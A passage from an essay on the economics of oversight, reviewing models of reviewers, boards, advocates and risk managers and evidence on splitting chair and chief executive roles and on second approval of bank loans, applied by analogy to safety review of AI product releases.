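The reviewer and the product team are likely to make the same errors when the reviewer uses the team's tests, reads its summary before forming a view, or learned the work in the same team. Both will miss a danger that none of the shared tests covers. Independence can matter more than skill. A reviewer who misses 40 per cent of unsafe releases, independently of the team, stops on average 1.8 of the 3 that reach her. The more accurate reviewer, whose misses are all releases the team also missed, stops only 1.

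Committees can also reduce error. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, start from the common belief that groups avoid some of the worst mistakes individuals make, and weigh that benefit against the working hours committees use. If three reviewers like the one in the example voted by majority and erred independently, they would pass 97.2 per cent of safe releases and 10.4 per cent of unsafe ones. The break-even ratio would then be about 0.9, so the split would be worthwhile even if an unsafe release did slightly less harm than a wrongly stopped one. However, three reviewers with the same blind spot would do no better than one, and would take three times the hours.

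Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralised. If one chief executive picks both the product head and the reviewer, a period of poor appointments may weaken both checks at once.

### Who really decides

The formula treats the product team's carefulness as fixed, but a team that knows someone else will check its work may become less careful. If it starts passing 50 per cent of unsafe releases instead of 30, five reach the reviewer and one goes out. Three would have gone out without her, so she prevents two, and the break-even ratio is about 4.3. With the poorly informed reviewer, who passes 60 per cent of unsafe releases, three still go out, so the company loses 8.55 safe releases without preventing any unsafe ones.

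*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the standard model of how oversight changes effort. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look identical until investigated. Each chooses how hard to investigate, and each may prefer a different project. If the superior has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because his proposal is usually acceptable to her and a blind choice might be disastrous. In that case he has real authority, although she still has formal authority.

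Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns the facts and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. Let *α* be the share of the best possible profit that she can expect from his favourite project. Ignoring the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α*

of that profit. A higher *E* helps her directly. But it also means that she overrules him more often, so his investigation is more likely to be wasted, and he investigates less.

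An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose the subordinate finds a good project 90 per cent of the time if she leaves him alone, and his effort falls in proportion to how much she investigates. If their interests are close, with *α* at 0.9, leaving him alone gives her 81 per cent of the best profit, and informing herself a fifth of the time gives her 72 per cent. If their interests are far apart, with *α* at 0.4, the figures are 36 and 43 per cent, so she does better by investigating.

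Aghion and Tirole limit this result to cases where the subordinate is searching for something good to do, and that limit matters a good deal for safety. When both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer monitoring always improves behaviour. An overseer who checks that a product team ran the tests it promised is therefore unlikely to discourage the team from looking for better products, though she might if she replaced the team's plans with her own.

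The rubber-stamping result also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project is never very bad for the superior. Aghion and Tirole mention a case where one possible project would lose her money and the subordinate can prove that he isn't proposing that one. Even a superior who knows nothing can then refuse to approve his proposal until he proves it. A reviewer in an AI company could similarly use a veto to make the product team show that a release is safe, without having to discover its dangers herself. But this works only if the team can produce evidence she can verify, and for new kinds of risk the team may have little to offer beyond its own opinion.

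Formal authority also weakens when it covers too much. A superior with many subordinates can't investigate each proposal, so real authority passes down to them. Aghion and Tirole find it optimal for a firm to overload its managers to some extent, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable. But a safety reviewer's job is to interfere, so overload is a defect in that role.

Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time the superior spends checking it before she gives in. In another of their examples, outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the document arrives usually have to accept it. So a reviewer who first sees a release a week before its date may have a formal veto but very little real authority.

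Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement between full delegation and prior approval, in which the subordinate starts without permission and the superior can stop him later at some cost. She will step in only when the expected loss from letting him continue exceeds that cost. This preserves more of his initiative than prior approval does, but it suits an AI release only if most of the harm comes slowly enough for someone to stop it.

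### What an executive tells a strict board

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may keep information from a superior who could use it to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira build a theory of boards on this problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007). In their model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better when it knows more. The chief executive wants the advice, but he also values control and prefers somewhat different projects from the shareholders. The board often depends on him to learn which facts matter.

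Let *V* be what better advice is worth to him. Let *T* be the rise in the probability that the board takes over the decision once he has informed it, and let *W* be what he loses if it does. He shares his information only if

*V* ≥ *T* × *W*.

In the model, a more independent board can oppose him more easily, so *T* rises with independence. If advice is worth 2 to him and control is worth 10, he shares information with the board only if doing so raises the chance of a takeover by no more than 20 percentage points.

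Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can do better with a board that is friendly to management, depending on how much the chief executive cares about control. If he cares little, he will talk to a fully independent board, and shareholders should have one. If he cares more, they may do best to reduce the board's independence until he is just willing to talk. If he cares a great deal, getting him to talk may require giving up too much independence. Shareholders should then choose a fully independent board and accept his silence, but only if the board has a reasonable chance of learning the facts without him.

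A safety team that runs its own tests can be strict without losing access to information. If it relies on what the product side chooses to mention, strictness may discourage disclosure unless the company can detect and punish silence. Adams and Ferreira assume that the board can't do this well, because busy directors can't tell what has been withheld. That assumption would hold less well if the safety team automatically received every test result, although people could still decide which tests to run.

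Adams and Ferreira also consider dividing the board in two, as some European countries do, with one body to advise the chief executive and another to monitor him. He can then speak freely to his advisers, provided they do not pass on what he tells them. The monitors should be fully independent, because making them friendlier would bring no benefit. They often know less as a result. Critics of German supervisory boards complain about this lack of information, but in the model it is sometimes worth accepting. An AI company could similarly place safety advisers inside the product team and have other people decide on the release. This would work badly if the advisers learned of a serious danger and did not report it.

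### Giving each cause its own advocate

The reviewer in the worked example is supposed to weigh both sides fairly. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason to hire two people who each argue for one side instead. In their model, a decision maker needs evidence for two opposed causes but can't observe how much effort goes into finding it. She can base an investigator's reward only on the resulting decision.

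Suppose an AI company will run a small trial of a product unless someone finds a strong reason to do more or to do less. It asks one investigator to look for both, and pays her a bonus if her findings move the decision away from the trial. Once she has found a strong reason for a full release, she has no incentive to look for an equally strong reason against it, because the two would cancel out, the company would go back to the trial, and she would lose her bonus. From outside, an investigator who found strong evidence on both sides looks much like one who found nothing.

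Using two investigators largely solves the problem. One earns a reward when the evidence leads to a full release, and the other when it leads to a cancellation, so each has a reason to search hard and to answer the other's case. *Advocates* therefore supports the case for partisan safety staff even if they are no wiser than the product team. A later article, *Partisan Advocates*, finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each side has its own advocate.

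This arrangement needs someone other than the advocates to decide. In the worked example, an advocate who argued against releases and also held the veto would resemble the overcautious reviewer, whose break-even ratio is 12. The arrangement also gives each advocate a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. The product team's advocate may know about a failure that the safety advocate has no way to find, so giving both advocates the same access to the tests matters more here than matching their skill at arguing.

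### People who carry out the decision

Fama and Jensen assign both proposing and carrying out a decision to one operational role. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) find a benefit in dividing these two steps between people who want different things, even if the person who carries out the decision has no formal say in it. In their model, an informed decision maker selects a project and an implementer, who may know less, has to carry it out.

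Suppose a product head always likes broad launches, and her engineers do too. She can order one whatever the evidence, since they will work hard on it anyway, so they learn nothing from her order about whether the launch is a good idea. If the engineers prefer limited launches, they will work hard on a broad one only if they believe the evidence supports it. She now risks a poorly executed launch if she orders a broad one against the evidence, so she pays more attention to the evidence. When she does order one, the engineers therefore have more reason to believe it is a good idea.

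In an earlier draft, Landier and colleagues (2005) describe this as "passive resistance" in the chain of command. Its direct drawback is that people tend to work less hard on a project they dislike, even when it is the right one. It is also a weak safeguard if the company can easily replace reluctant engineers, or if releasing a model takes very little further effort once it exists.

Some evidence from companies supports the general idea. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, count senior executives as independent if they joined the firm before the current chief executive took office. Firms with a smaller share of such executives had more managerial slack and lower profitability. But a new chief executive at a struggling firm may also bring in a new team, in which case poor results would be the cause of the smaller share, not its effect.

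Landier, Sraer and Thesmar also apply a similar hierarchy to a bank's trading floor. A trader chooses an asset and a risk manager approves or rejects it. They study when the risk manager's independence fails to protect the bank. Unlike the implementer in their other model, this risk manager has formal authority.

### Where the advice conflicts

The models differ most obviously on how close the overseer should be to the person she oversees. Adams and Ferreira may want her to be friendly so that he will share information, while Dewatripont and Tirole want her to be opposed to him so that she will search for it. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about where information originates. Friendliness matters more when nearly all the information starts with the product team, because a hostile overseer would hear less of it, and matters less when the safety team can produce its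 own.

The models also differ on the effect of adding more checks. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, another independent approval always reduces the number of bad projects that get through. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate may respond to more interference by investigating less, which can undo some of the gain. When several overseers have conflicting interests, a veto may be more likely, but the subordinate may also play them off against each other. I expect the case for another check to be strongest where the overseer enforces a known rule and weakest where she second-guesses a creative choice.

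All of these models simplify what happens after a refusal. In the worked example, a stopped release never ships, but a real product team would usually repair it and try again. The chance to retry makes a wrong refusal less harmful. It can make a correct refusal more valuable if the repair works, or less valuable if the team learns only how to get past the reviewer.

The models also assume fixed preferences, so none of the five shows how a reviewer who sits next to the product team for two years may come to share its views. They barely cover blame after an accident or the ambitions of a safety head who would like a product job.

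These models also omit harm to outsiders, because the superior in them cares about her own payoff or the shareholders'. Omitting that harm could reverse the decision in the worked example. If the true cost ratio is 10 but the company bears only a fifth of the harm from an unsafe release, the ratio it faces is 2. That is below the 3.6 threshold, so it decides against the reviewer.

Finally, a company would have trouble estimating the values in the formula, because it never sees the accidents that its refusals prevented. It could get a rough value for *q* by slipping a few releases with known faults into the queue and counting how many the reviewer passes. But this test would leave out the faults that worry people most, because nobody yet knows how to plant them.

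## Company records: splitting the chair from the chief executive

Listed companies publish their profits, share prices and the names of their chairs and chief executives, so researchers can compare split and combined leadership across hundreds of companies. Few other kinds of oversight leave such full records.

By the mid-1990s several comparisons seemed to favour splitting the two roles, including two that Brickley and colleagues describe. Rechner and Dalton (1991) compared 141 companies that kept the same leadership arrangement from 1978 to 1983. About a fifth had split leadership, and these consistently did better on several accounting measures. But they did not adjust for other differences between the two groups, such as size. Pi and Timme (1993) did adjust for size in a sample of banks, and found lower costs and higher returns on assets where leadership was split.

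Baliga and colleagues (1996) were more doubtful, and saw little evidence overall that splitting the posts improves performance. Only 12 of their 181 industrial companies had split leadership throughout 1986 to 1991, while 111 had combined leadership and 58 changed. However, companies that moved from combined to split leadership did better in the long run than those that stayed combined.

### Who chaired large American companies in 1988

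Brickley and colleagues suspected that these studies had misread what a split usually is. They started from the *Forbes* magazine survey of executive pay and established who held the two posts at 661 large American companies at the end of 1988:

- 535 companies (81 per cent) had combined leadership.
- 93 (14 per cent) had split leadership.
- 33 (5 per cent) had no chair.

At 61 of the 93 companies that split the roles, the chair was a former chief executive or president of the same company. Another 15 chairs were founders, or current or former officers of the company, its parent or an affiliate. Only 17 companies, or 2.6 per cent of all those studied, had a separate chair who had never worked for the business.

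Several of those 17 chairs were hardly outsiders. The chair of Spiegel controlled its voting shares, and the family of Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel's chair was its largest shareholder, with 34 per cent. The chairs of Compaq and Tandem had been with their companies since the founding. Eleven of the 17 companies were financial firms, whose chairs had sat on the board for an average of 17.5 years. In eight of the eleven, the chair owned more shares than the chief executive.

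Brickley and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between these 17 companies and the rest, but 17 companies are too few to reveal an effect of any plausible size. Suppose the standard deviation of annual share returns across companies is 30 percentage points (an invented figure). The average for 17 companies would then have a standard error of 30 ÷ √17, or about 7 points. The gap would have to be roughly 14 points a year to be statistically significant, and nobody expects an independent chair to raise returns by that much. The researchers would therefore probably have found no significant difference even if independent chairs were useful or mildly harmful.

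A larger sample of the same kind would not have helped much either, because most of the oversight in it would have come from owners and company veterans rather than real outsiders.

### Why success and combined leadership go together

Companies decide whether to combine the roles of chair and chief executive partly based on how they are doing, so a difference in performance may be a cause of the choice rather than its effect. This is known as the selection problem. For example, if a company makes its chief executive chair only after several good years, its past results will look better than those of a company whose chief executive is still being evaluated, even if the extra title changes nothing.

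Brickley and colleagues followed 50 chief executives who had held the job for less than three years in 1988 and were not yet chair. By 1993, 24 of them had become chair, and seven had lost the job and held no seat on the board. Five were still chief executive under a separate chair, who in each case was a founder or long-serving officer with a large shareholding. Another five had given up the job but stayed on the board, and nine had left the data because another company had bought theirs.

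The 24 chief executives who became chair had a median share return of 5.4 per cent a year before promotion. For the seven who left, the median return up to their departure was minus 28.4 per cent. After subtracting the typical return in each industry, the figures were 3.4 and minus 24.6 per cent. The gap in accounting profits was smaller and mostly not significant. Much of the apparent effect of combining the two roles may therefore be the earlier good performance that led to the promotion.

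Pi and Timme included any bank that had kept the same arrangement for two years, so many of their banks with separate posts were probably in the middle of a succession. Their study may partly compare new chief executives with established ones. Rechner and Dalton avoided this problem by requiring six years without a change, but so few large companies kept the posts apart for that long that their group with separate posts must have consisted mostly of smaller firms.

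In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary used records from 1920 to 2011 and found that boards become more independent when a new chief executive arrives and less independent the longer that executive stays, especially after good results. Chief executives also become more likely to chair the board as their tenure lengthens.

This may be a reward for proven ability, or it may be a successful executive using his strength to escape supervision. Brickley and colleagues looked for signs of the second explanation in pay data. Chief executives who were also chair earned more, but not significantly more after adjusting for company size, time in the job and share performance. However, *When Does CEO Duality Add Value*, a conference paper, cites studies in which combined leadership went with higher pay and a weaker link between bad results and the chief executive's departure. It treats both findings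 as support for the conflict-of-interest view. The second is more worrying, because dismissing a failing chief executive is the board's most important act of oversight. But selection affects this finding too, since a chief executive who earned the chair through years of good results may deserve more patience after a bad year.

### Profits and share prices

Brickley and colleagues then repeated the usual comparison on their own data. The table gives medians for the 93 split and 535 combined companies. The last two columns are based on each company's result minus the industry median.

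| Measure | Split | Combined | Split, against industry | Combined, against industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital, 1988 | 13.8% | 15.2% | +2.4% | +1.2% |
| Return on capital, 1989–91 | 12.4% | 12.6% | +2.7% | +0.3% |
| Share return, 1988 | 10.6% | 17.1% | −2.5% | +1.0% |
| Share return, 1989–91 | 9.1% | 13.5% | +4.0% | +2.4% |

Companies that combined the two roles did better than those that split them on all four unadjusted measures. When results were adjusted for industry, they did worse on three, although chance could explain most of the adjusted differences. Some of their apparent advantage therefore probably came from the industries they were in. When Brickley and colleagues also controlled for size, time in office and whether the company was a financial firm, combining the roles was associated with better results on seven of the eight measures, and three of those differences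 were statistically significant.

They reasonably take this as evidence against the claim that split companies do better. It is weaker evidence that combined companies do better, because the adjustments do not remove the selection problem. Their check on Pi and Timme found no significant difference in accounting performance among 130 banks and thrifts, but it is also limited, because only 14 of these had split leadership.

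Medians also don't show how widely results vary. One powerful person might produce both more big successes and more disasters than two people who must persuade each other, yet the median could be the same. Someone mainly concerned with avoiding disaster would need to know how often each arrangement leads to one.

Share prices offer another test, because investors react to news before it affects profits. Brickley and colleagues searched the *Wall Street Journal* for 1984 to 1991 and found 102 companies that announced they were splitting the roles of chair and chief executive, and 162 that announced they were combining them. For each announcement they measured the abnormal return, which is the share price's movement over two days beyond that expected from the movement of the general market.

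When companies split the two roles, the average abnormal return was plus 0.72 per cent, which could be due to chance, and half the companies gained. For the 61 splits with no other company news on the days measured, the average was minus 0.71 per cent, a fall that was statistically significant on one test but not on two others. For companies that combined the two roles, the average was plus 0.14 per cent.

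Shares moved more in two small groups of companies that combined the posts. They gained 2.43 per cent in the 10 cases where a new person took both posts, and lost 2.08 per cent in the 18 cases where the chair took over the chief executive's job. In the second group, the chair is typically a former chief executive who returns because his successor has failed, so investors may have been reacting to the failure.

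Only five of the 102 splits matched the reform under debate, which was to keep the chief executive and appoint someone else as chair. In another 76, the chair kept his post and appointed a new chief executive. These chairs were 63.5 years old on average, and the change was an ordinary step towards retirement. Investors had probably expected many of these changes and so had little reason to trade on them. To address this, Brickley and colleagues looked at less predictable combinations, such as those where the previous chair was under 59, and again found no significant reaction. They had no comparable way to enlarge the group of five splits that matched the reform.

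An average near zero can also hide gains at some companies and losses at others. According to *When Does CEO Duality Add Value*, Palmon and Wald (2002) found that small companies lost value when they announced a split and large ones gained. But Faleye (2007) found that complex companies, which he identified partly by size, were worth more under combined leadership, while simple ones were worth less. Palmon and Wald's result fits Fama and Jensen's theory better, because Fama and Jensen expect complex organisations, rather than simple ones, to separate oversight from operation. The two studies conflict, so that prediction remains unsettled.

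### The argument from survival

Brickley and colleagues also note that hardly any large American company had an independent outsider in the chair. They infer that either an independent chair was unsuitable for most of these companies or nearly all of them were badly organised. They think nobody should accept the second possibility without a convincing explanation of how a practice that destroys wealth could survive for so long in a competitive market.

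One such explanation is that competition hurts a company only for being worse than its rivals. If almost all large companies share a flaw, none of them loses customers to a competitor because of it. If combined leadership wasted 1 per cent of a company's value, a buyer could not recover the expense of a takeover by correcting that alone. Only the board could then make the change, and under combined leadership the person who would lose power leads the board. A moderately wasteful practice could therefore last, though this does not prove that combined leadership was wasteful.

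Practice in other countries makes the inference harder still. Brickley and colleagues cite figures from Dalton and Kesner (1987), who found combined leadership at 82 per cent of companies in the United States, 30 per cent in Britain and 11 per cent in Japan. If survival were good evidence of efficiency, it would have favoured combining the roles in the United States and separating them in Japan. Perhaps each arrangement suited local laws and patterns of share ownership, but then somebody has to identify those conditions before using the American figure to judge a reform that might change them.

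In the United States, the share of S&P 500 boards with split leadership rose from 27 per cent in 2004 to 61 per cent in 2025, and the share with independent chairs rose from 9 to 42 per cent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 U.S. Board Index* (2025). *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Marchis-Mouren, 2026), which counts slightly differently, puts independent chairs at 39 per cent of the S&P 500 in 2025 and chief executives who also chair at 42 per cent. In the Russell 3000, a broader index, chief executives chair 34 per cent of boards.

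For much of that period, companies that split the roles often still lacked an independent chair. Leblanc and Pick's *Separation of Chair and CEO Roles* reports that 37 per cent of S&P 500 companies had split the roles in 2009, but only 16 per cent had a truly independent chair.

New chief executives now rarely get both posts at once. In 1988, Brickley and colleagues' sample included 53 chief executives with less than a year in the job, and 64 per cent of them were already chair. Using a similar but not identical measure, Marchis-Mouren finds that only 3 of 65 incoming S&P 500 chief executives in 2025 became chair at the same time. Handing over the two posts in stages is still common. She cites research showing that in roughly half of American successions since 2020, the outgoing chief executive stayed on as executive chair, usually for about two years.

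If survival shows that an arrangement is efficient, then split leadership would now be the efficient one. A defender of combined leadership could reply that pressure from investors and regulators, not efficiency, produced the change. That may be right, but custom and pressure could also explain why combined leadership was so common in 1988.

Shareholders' votes are better evidence of what they want, since they bear the financial result. Marchis-Mouren reports that proposals to separate the posts generally win a percentage of the vote in the low 30s, and that very few passed between 2020 and 2025. Vanguard and BlackRock, two of the largest investors, generally support such proposals only if they have serious concerns about the board. Most shareholders apparently do not expect a compulsory split to make them much richer, at least where an independent director already leads the other outside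 directors.

### What happens after a promotion

Studies comparing the two arrangements have not settled which is better. In a 2014 literature review by Krause and two colleagues, a third of the studies found no relation between leadership structure and performance, a sixth found that companies with combined roles did better, and another sixth found that they did worse. In the remaining third, the result depended on the circumstances. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026) cites a later review of 314 studies and also describes the evidence as mixed. These mixed results do not show that the true effect is zero, because studies that share a selection problem can all be wrong.

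Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan (2021) study selection directly in *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO–chair duality*. They collected more than 18,000 yearly company records from 1995 to 2010, followed outcomes as late as 2018, and focused on companies that use the relay Vancil described. In their account, the trial period is mainly meant to let the board learn how able its new chief executive is.

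In an earlier draft, Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan (2016) express this as a small model. The result in a given period, *y*, is the chief executive's ability plus luck. Before seeing any results, the board expects an ability of *α*₀. After the first result, *y*₁, its new estimate is

*α*₁ = *w* × *α*₀ + (1 − *w*) × *y*₁, where *w* = σ²(luck) ÷ [σ²(ability) + σ²(luck)].

When luck varies much more than ability, the weight *w* is large and a good year should hardly change the board's opinion. Suppose that ability differs between chief executives by 5 percentage points of annual return, that luck differs by 10, and that the board expects a new chief executive to add nothing. Then *w* is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. If he beats the market by 15 points in his first year, the board should estimate his ability at 3 points and may well make him chair.

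Next year he will beat the market by 3 points on average, down from 15. Someone who compares only the company's results before and after the promotion will see a 12-point fall and may conclude that combined leadership made him complacent, even though the title had no effect. This regression to the mean biases comparisons over time against combined leadership, whereas comparing companies at a single date tends to favour it.

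To correct for this, Jayaraman and colleagues matched each promoted chief executive's company with another that had similar characteristics and earlier results but had always or never combined the posts. Compared with these matches, the promoted executives' companies had better accounting performance for two years after the promotion and no difference later. Their share returns were no different for two years and then were lower.

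The later fall came mainly from companies with boards beholden to the chief executive and from industries where firms are similar. In such industries a board can judge its chief executive against those of other firms, so it has less need of a trial. There was no such fall in more varied industries. The draft had found no shortfall in share returns, so the published version is less favourable to combined leadership. Matching can equalise only what the researchers can measure, and directors may promote someone for reasons that are not in the data.

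Some of their other findings make it unlikely that a simple grab for power is the main explanation. Chief executives were promoted sooner when the board was less beholden to them. When the promotion came within three years, the shares rose 1.31 per cent on the news, presumably because investors took it as a sign that directors who had watched the chief executive closely thought highly of him. Share prices did not react significantly to later promotions.

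In the theory, bargaining gives companies another reason to combine the posts, separate from the quality of decisions. A board can promise good pay and later break its word. In the draft's model, a chief executive who is also chair can more easily hold the board to its promises, so he has less reason to leave. Consistent with this, companies made their chief executives chair sooner when their whole industry was doing well and rivals could afford to hire talented executives away.

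### What kind of split, and what kind of chair

The five splits in which a sitting chief executive lost the chair differ in substance from routine successions. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO-Board Chair Separation* (2013), Krause and Semadeni compare three types of split and warn companies against demoting the chief executive merely because a split is considered best practice. Their research links a split to a possible turnaround at companies doing badly and to a decline at companies doing well. This fits the idea that a company should change its oversight only when something is wrong. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, however, so the result is convincing only to the extent that their comparisons account for it.

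Another reason for the mixed results is that people with the title of chair can do very different jobs. Leblanc and Pick describe interviews by Andargachew Zelleke with more than 50 directors of large British and American companies. Some separate chairs in Britain helped to make strategy and did executive work, while others did almost nothing but monitor. Where the boundary between the roles was unclear, disputes over responsibilities could distract chairs and chief executives, which is a drawback of shared authority.

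Leblanc and Pick also draw on observations of board meetings. In an American study of five boards, the two with the most troubled discussions both had separate chairs, while one of the boards that questioned its managers hardest had the same person as chair and chief executive. At a financial institution with a quiet separate chair, the chief executive paced, pounded the table and shouted. Five boards are too few to show how common any of this is, but they suggest why researchers who record only whether different people hold the two roles might find no consistent effect.

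### Splits that came from outside

The selection problem would be smaller if somebody else made companies split the posts at a time they had not chosen. Britain came close to this in December 1992, when a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code asking listed companies to give the two posts to different people. In *One Man Two Hats*, Dahya, Galguera Garcia and van Bommel (2009) examined 1,124 British industrial companies between 1989 and 1996. They reported that companies that split the posts to follow the code did not improve, either in absolute terms or against several groups of similar companies.

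This is some of the best evidence against a large general benefit for shareholders. It also counts against a large general harm, because one might have expected companies that split the roles under pressure to suffer. But the code did not force companies to comply, so those that split the roles were still partly self-selected.

Dahya, McConnell and Travlos explain that the code also called for at least three outside directors, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of splitting the posts. They found that chief executives became more likely to lose their jobs over poor results after the code appeared, mainly at companies that adopted it, so oversight apparently became stricter. But in 2007 Dahya and McConnell attributed the improvement in company performance to the additional outside directors and found no effect from splitting the posts. Fauver and colleagues (2017) likewise found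 no effect of a split on company value in a study of governance reforms in 41 countries.

Some of the British evidence differs. Dahya, Lonie and Power found that investors reacted well when companies split the posts and badly when they combined them, and that accounting performance seemed to decline after a combination. That decline would be expected if British companies, too, promoted chief executives after unusually good years. The investors' reaction is harder to dismiss, although they may have been responding to other news about the company that day.

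In the United States, the pressure to split the posts came from investors. Dey, Engel and Liu found in *CEO and board chair roles* (2011) that companies that split them under this pressure had significantly lower share returns at the announcement and performed worse afterwards. A 2012 news item about the research, reposted on a blog as *To split CEO or not to* (2023), puts these companies' return on assets 1.8 per cent below that of companies that split without pressure and 3.4 per cent below that of a control group.

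Investors tend to campaign for a split at companies they already distrust, so the poor results might have come anyway. But Dey and colleagues also found that the losses were greater at companies whose characteristics normally go with combined leadership. Existing trouble alone could explain this only if it was worst at those same companies. They also found that a chief executive's pay depended less on performance after a split, so companies that strengthened one restraint on the chief executive tended to weaken another.

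In *CEO duality and firm performance*, Yang and Zhao (2014) studied how American companies performed when the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States changed the competition they faced. The agreement was in doubt until the Canadian election of November 1988, so companies could not easily have arranged their boards in advance to suit it. The study found that, when competition changed, companies whose chief executive also chaired the board did 3 to 4 per cent better than those that split the roles.

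Their method, difference in differences, compares how much each group changed, which removes any constant gap between the groups. An earlier draft, *When Does CEO Duality Add Value*, gives more detail. It covers 424 large companies from 1984 to 1993 and sorts them by whether the two roles were split or combined in 1988, before the agreement took effect. In an industry with the average tariff, the ratio of market value to assets fell by about 6 per cent at companies with split roles and did not fall at companies with combined roles. The estimate grew when Yang and Zhao kept only companies that never changed their arrangement, so companies trying out a chief executive before also making them chair probably did not produce it.

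The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The published figure is little more than half the draft's, and about 83 per cent of the companies had combined leadership, so the comparison group was small. More importantly, the agreement changed how much competition companies faced but did not change their boards, so the result concerns the value of combined leadership when conditions shift quickly. The advantage was greater where information costs were higher, as one would expect if a single leader saves the time needed to brief a separate chair. Yang and Zhao write in the draft that an event that made it easier for chief executives to entrench themselves might have favoured split leadership.

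The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 led to tighter rules on the independence of American boards. Shim (2018), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, found that the change reduced performance at companies that had separated the two roles in 2001, and that the effect was weaker where one person held both. One interpretation is that independent directors and a separate chair do some of the same work, so a company that already has one gains less from the other.

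Investors also seem to judge the choice by a company's circumstances. Fortune (2023) describes research by Goergen in which share prices rose when companies under greater threat combined the posts, while investors preferred independent chairs at mature, complex companies with large market shares or cash reserves. A chief executive can waste more when the company has a lot of spare cash, while delay does more harm to a company in crisis. Many AI companies are growing fast and face strong competition, so investors who follow this pattern would probably favour giving one person both posts, whatever the effect on people who do not own shares.

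## Bank records: risk officers and loan approval

A board chair rarely refuses a particular proposal, so company records cannot show which losses a separate chair prevented. Loan approval is closer to an AI company's decision about a release. Some employees earn money for the bank by lending, others can refuse a loan, and the bank can count the bad loans within a few years.

In *Playing the devil's advocate*, Berg (2014) studied about 76,000 mortgage applications that a large European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank paid its loan officers by the volume they lent and its risk managers a fixed salary. When too many borrowers defaulted, people blamed risk management, not the loan officers.

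### Which loans needed a second approval

A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details into the bank's system, which calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The percentage could exceed 100 because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees. The bank rejected applications rated 9 or worse outright. For the rest, the rating and the percentage determined whether the loan officer could approve the loan alone.

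Until April 2009, only loans above 100 per cent of the property's value needed a risk manager's approval. From May 2009, the bank also required approval for loans between 90 and 100 per cent of the value with ratings of 6 to 8, and for loans between 72 and 90 per cent with a rating of 8.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents on screen, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and usually decided within a day or two. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishment, but they had not budgeted for the work and could not cover it from their income. The risk manager refused the loan, whereas a loan officer paid by volume had good reason to overlook the repairs.

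### What happened at the cutoff

Loans that a risk manager had approved defaulted slightly more often than other loans, at 3.18 against 2.81 per cent. The bank sent risk managers the riskier applications, so this difference is a poor measure of their effect. Berg therefore compared loans just above and below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. An applicant rated 6 is only slightly riskier than one rated 5, but after May 2009 only the applicant rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval.

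The table gives default rates for loans of 90 to 100 per cent of the property's value. Berg counted a loan as in default if, within two years, the borrower was 90 days behind or unlikely to pay.

| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 | Who approved from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.26% | 3.42% | Loan officer alone |
| 5 | 9.36% | 4.36% | Loan officer alone |
| 6 | 14.15% | 2.54% | Risk manager too |
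| 7 | 17.44% | 3.46% | Risk manager too |
| 8 | 15.97% | 4.84% | Risk manager too |

Borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5 before the change, but less often afterwards. After allowing for the usual rise in defaults as ratings worsen, Berg estimates that the risk manager's involvement cut the chance of default by about two-thirds, or 2.8 percentage points.

He also compared the two periods. Defaults fell in every row while the economy was improving. If the rate for rating 6 had fallen only in proportion to the rate for rating 5, it would have ended at about 6.6 per cent, not 2.54. In a fuller calculation covering all the loans that the new rule affected, Berg estimates the reduction in the odds of default at nearly 60 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before May 2009, and the fall was abrupt. The version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*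 (Berg, 2015) also reports a reduction of more than half.

A loan officer who wanted to avoid the risk manager could have changed an input to turn a rating of 6 into a 5. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that loan officers paid by volume do manipulate ratings, even those that use only hard information such as income. If they did this mostly for their worst applicants, loans just above the cutoff would look bad for reasons unrelated to the risk manager. The bank had kept the officers' first entries, so Berg could use the original ratings. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, though it became less certain. An AI company that requires a safety review only above some test score would have the same problem if the product team ran the test.

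This is good evidence that the second approval caused the fall in defaults, at least for loans near the cutoff at one bank, but weaker evidence about why. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg attributes the effect to "Same information, different incentives", and he sees the results as support for Dewatripont and Tirole's idea of opposed advocates. He found no sign that the effect depended on the loan officer's experience or on whether the applicant was already a customer. But those checks are imprecise, and the bank never varied how it paid its risk managers. Berg's data therefore cannot separate the benefit of an independent overseer from the benefit of any second reader. A second loan officer, also paid by volume, might have noticed the missing repair budget too.

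### The good loans lost

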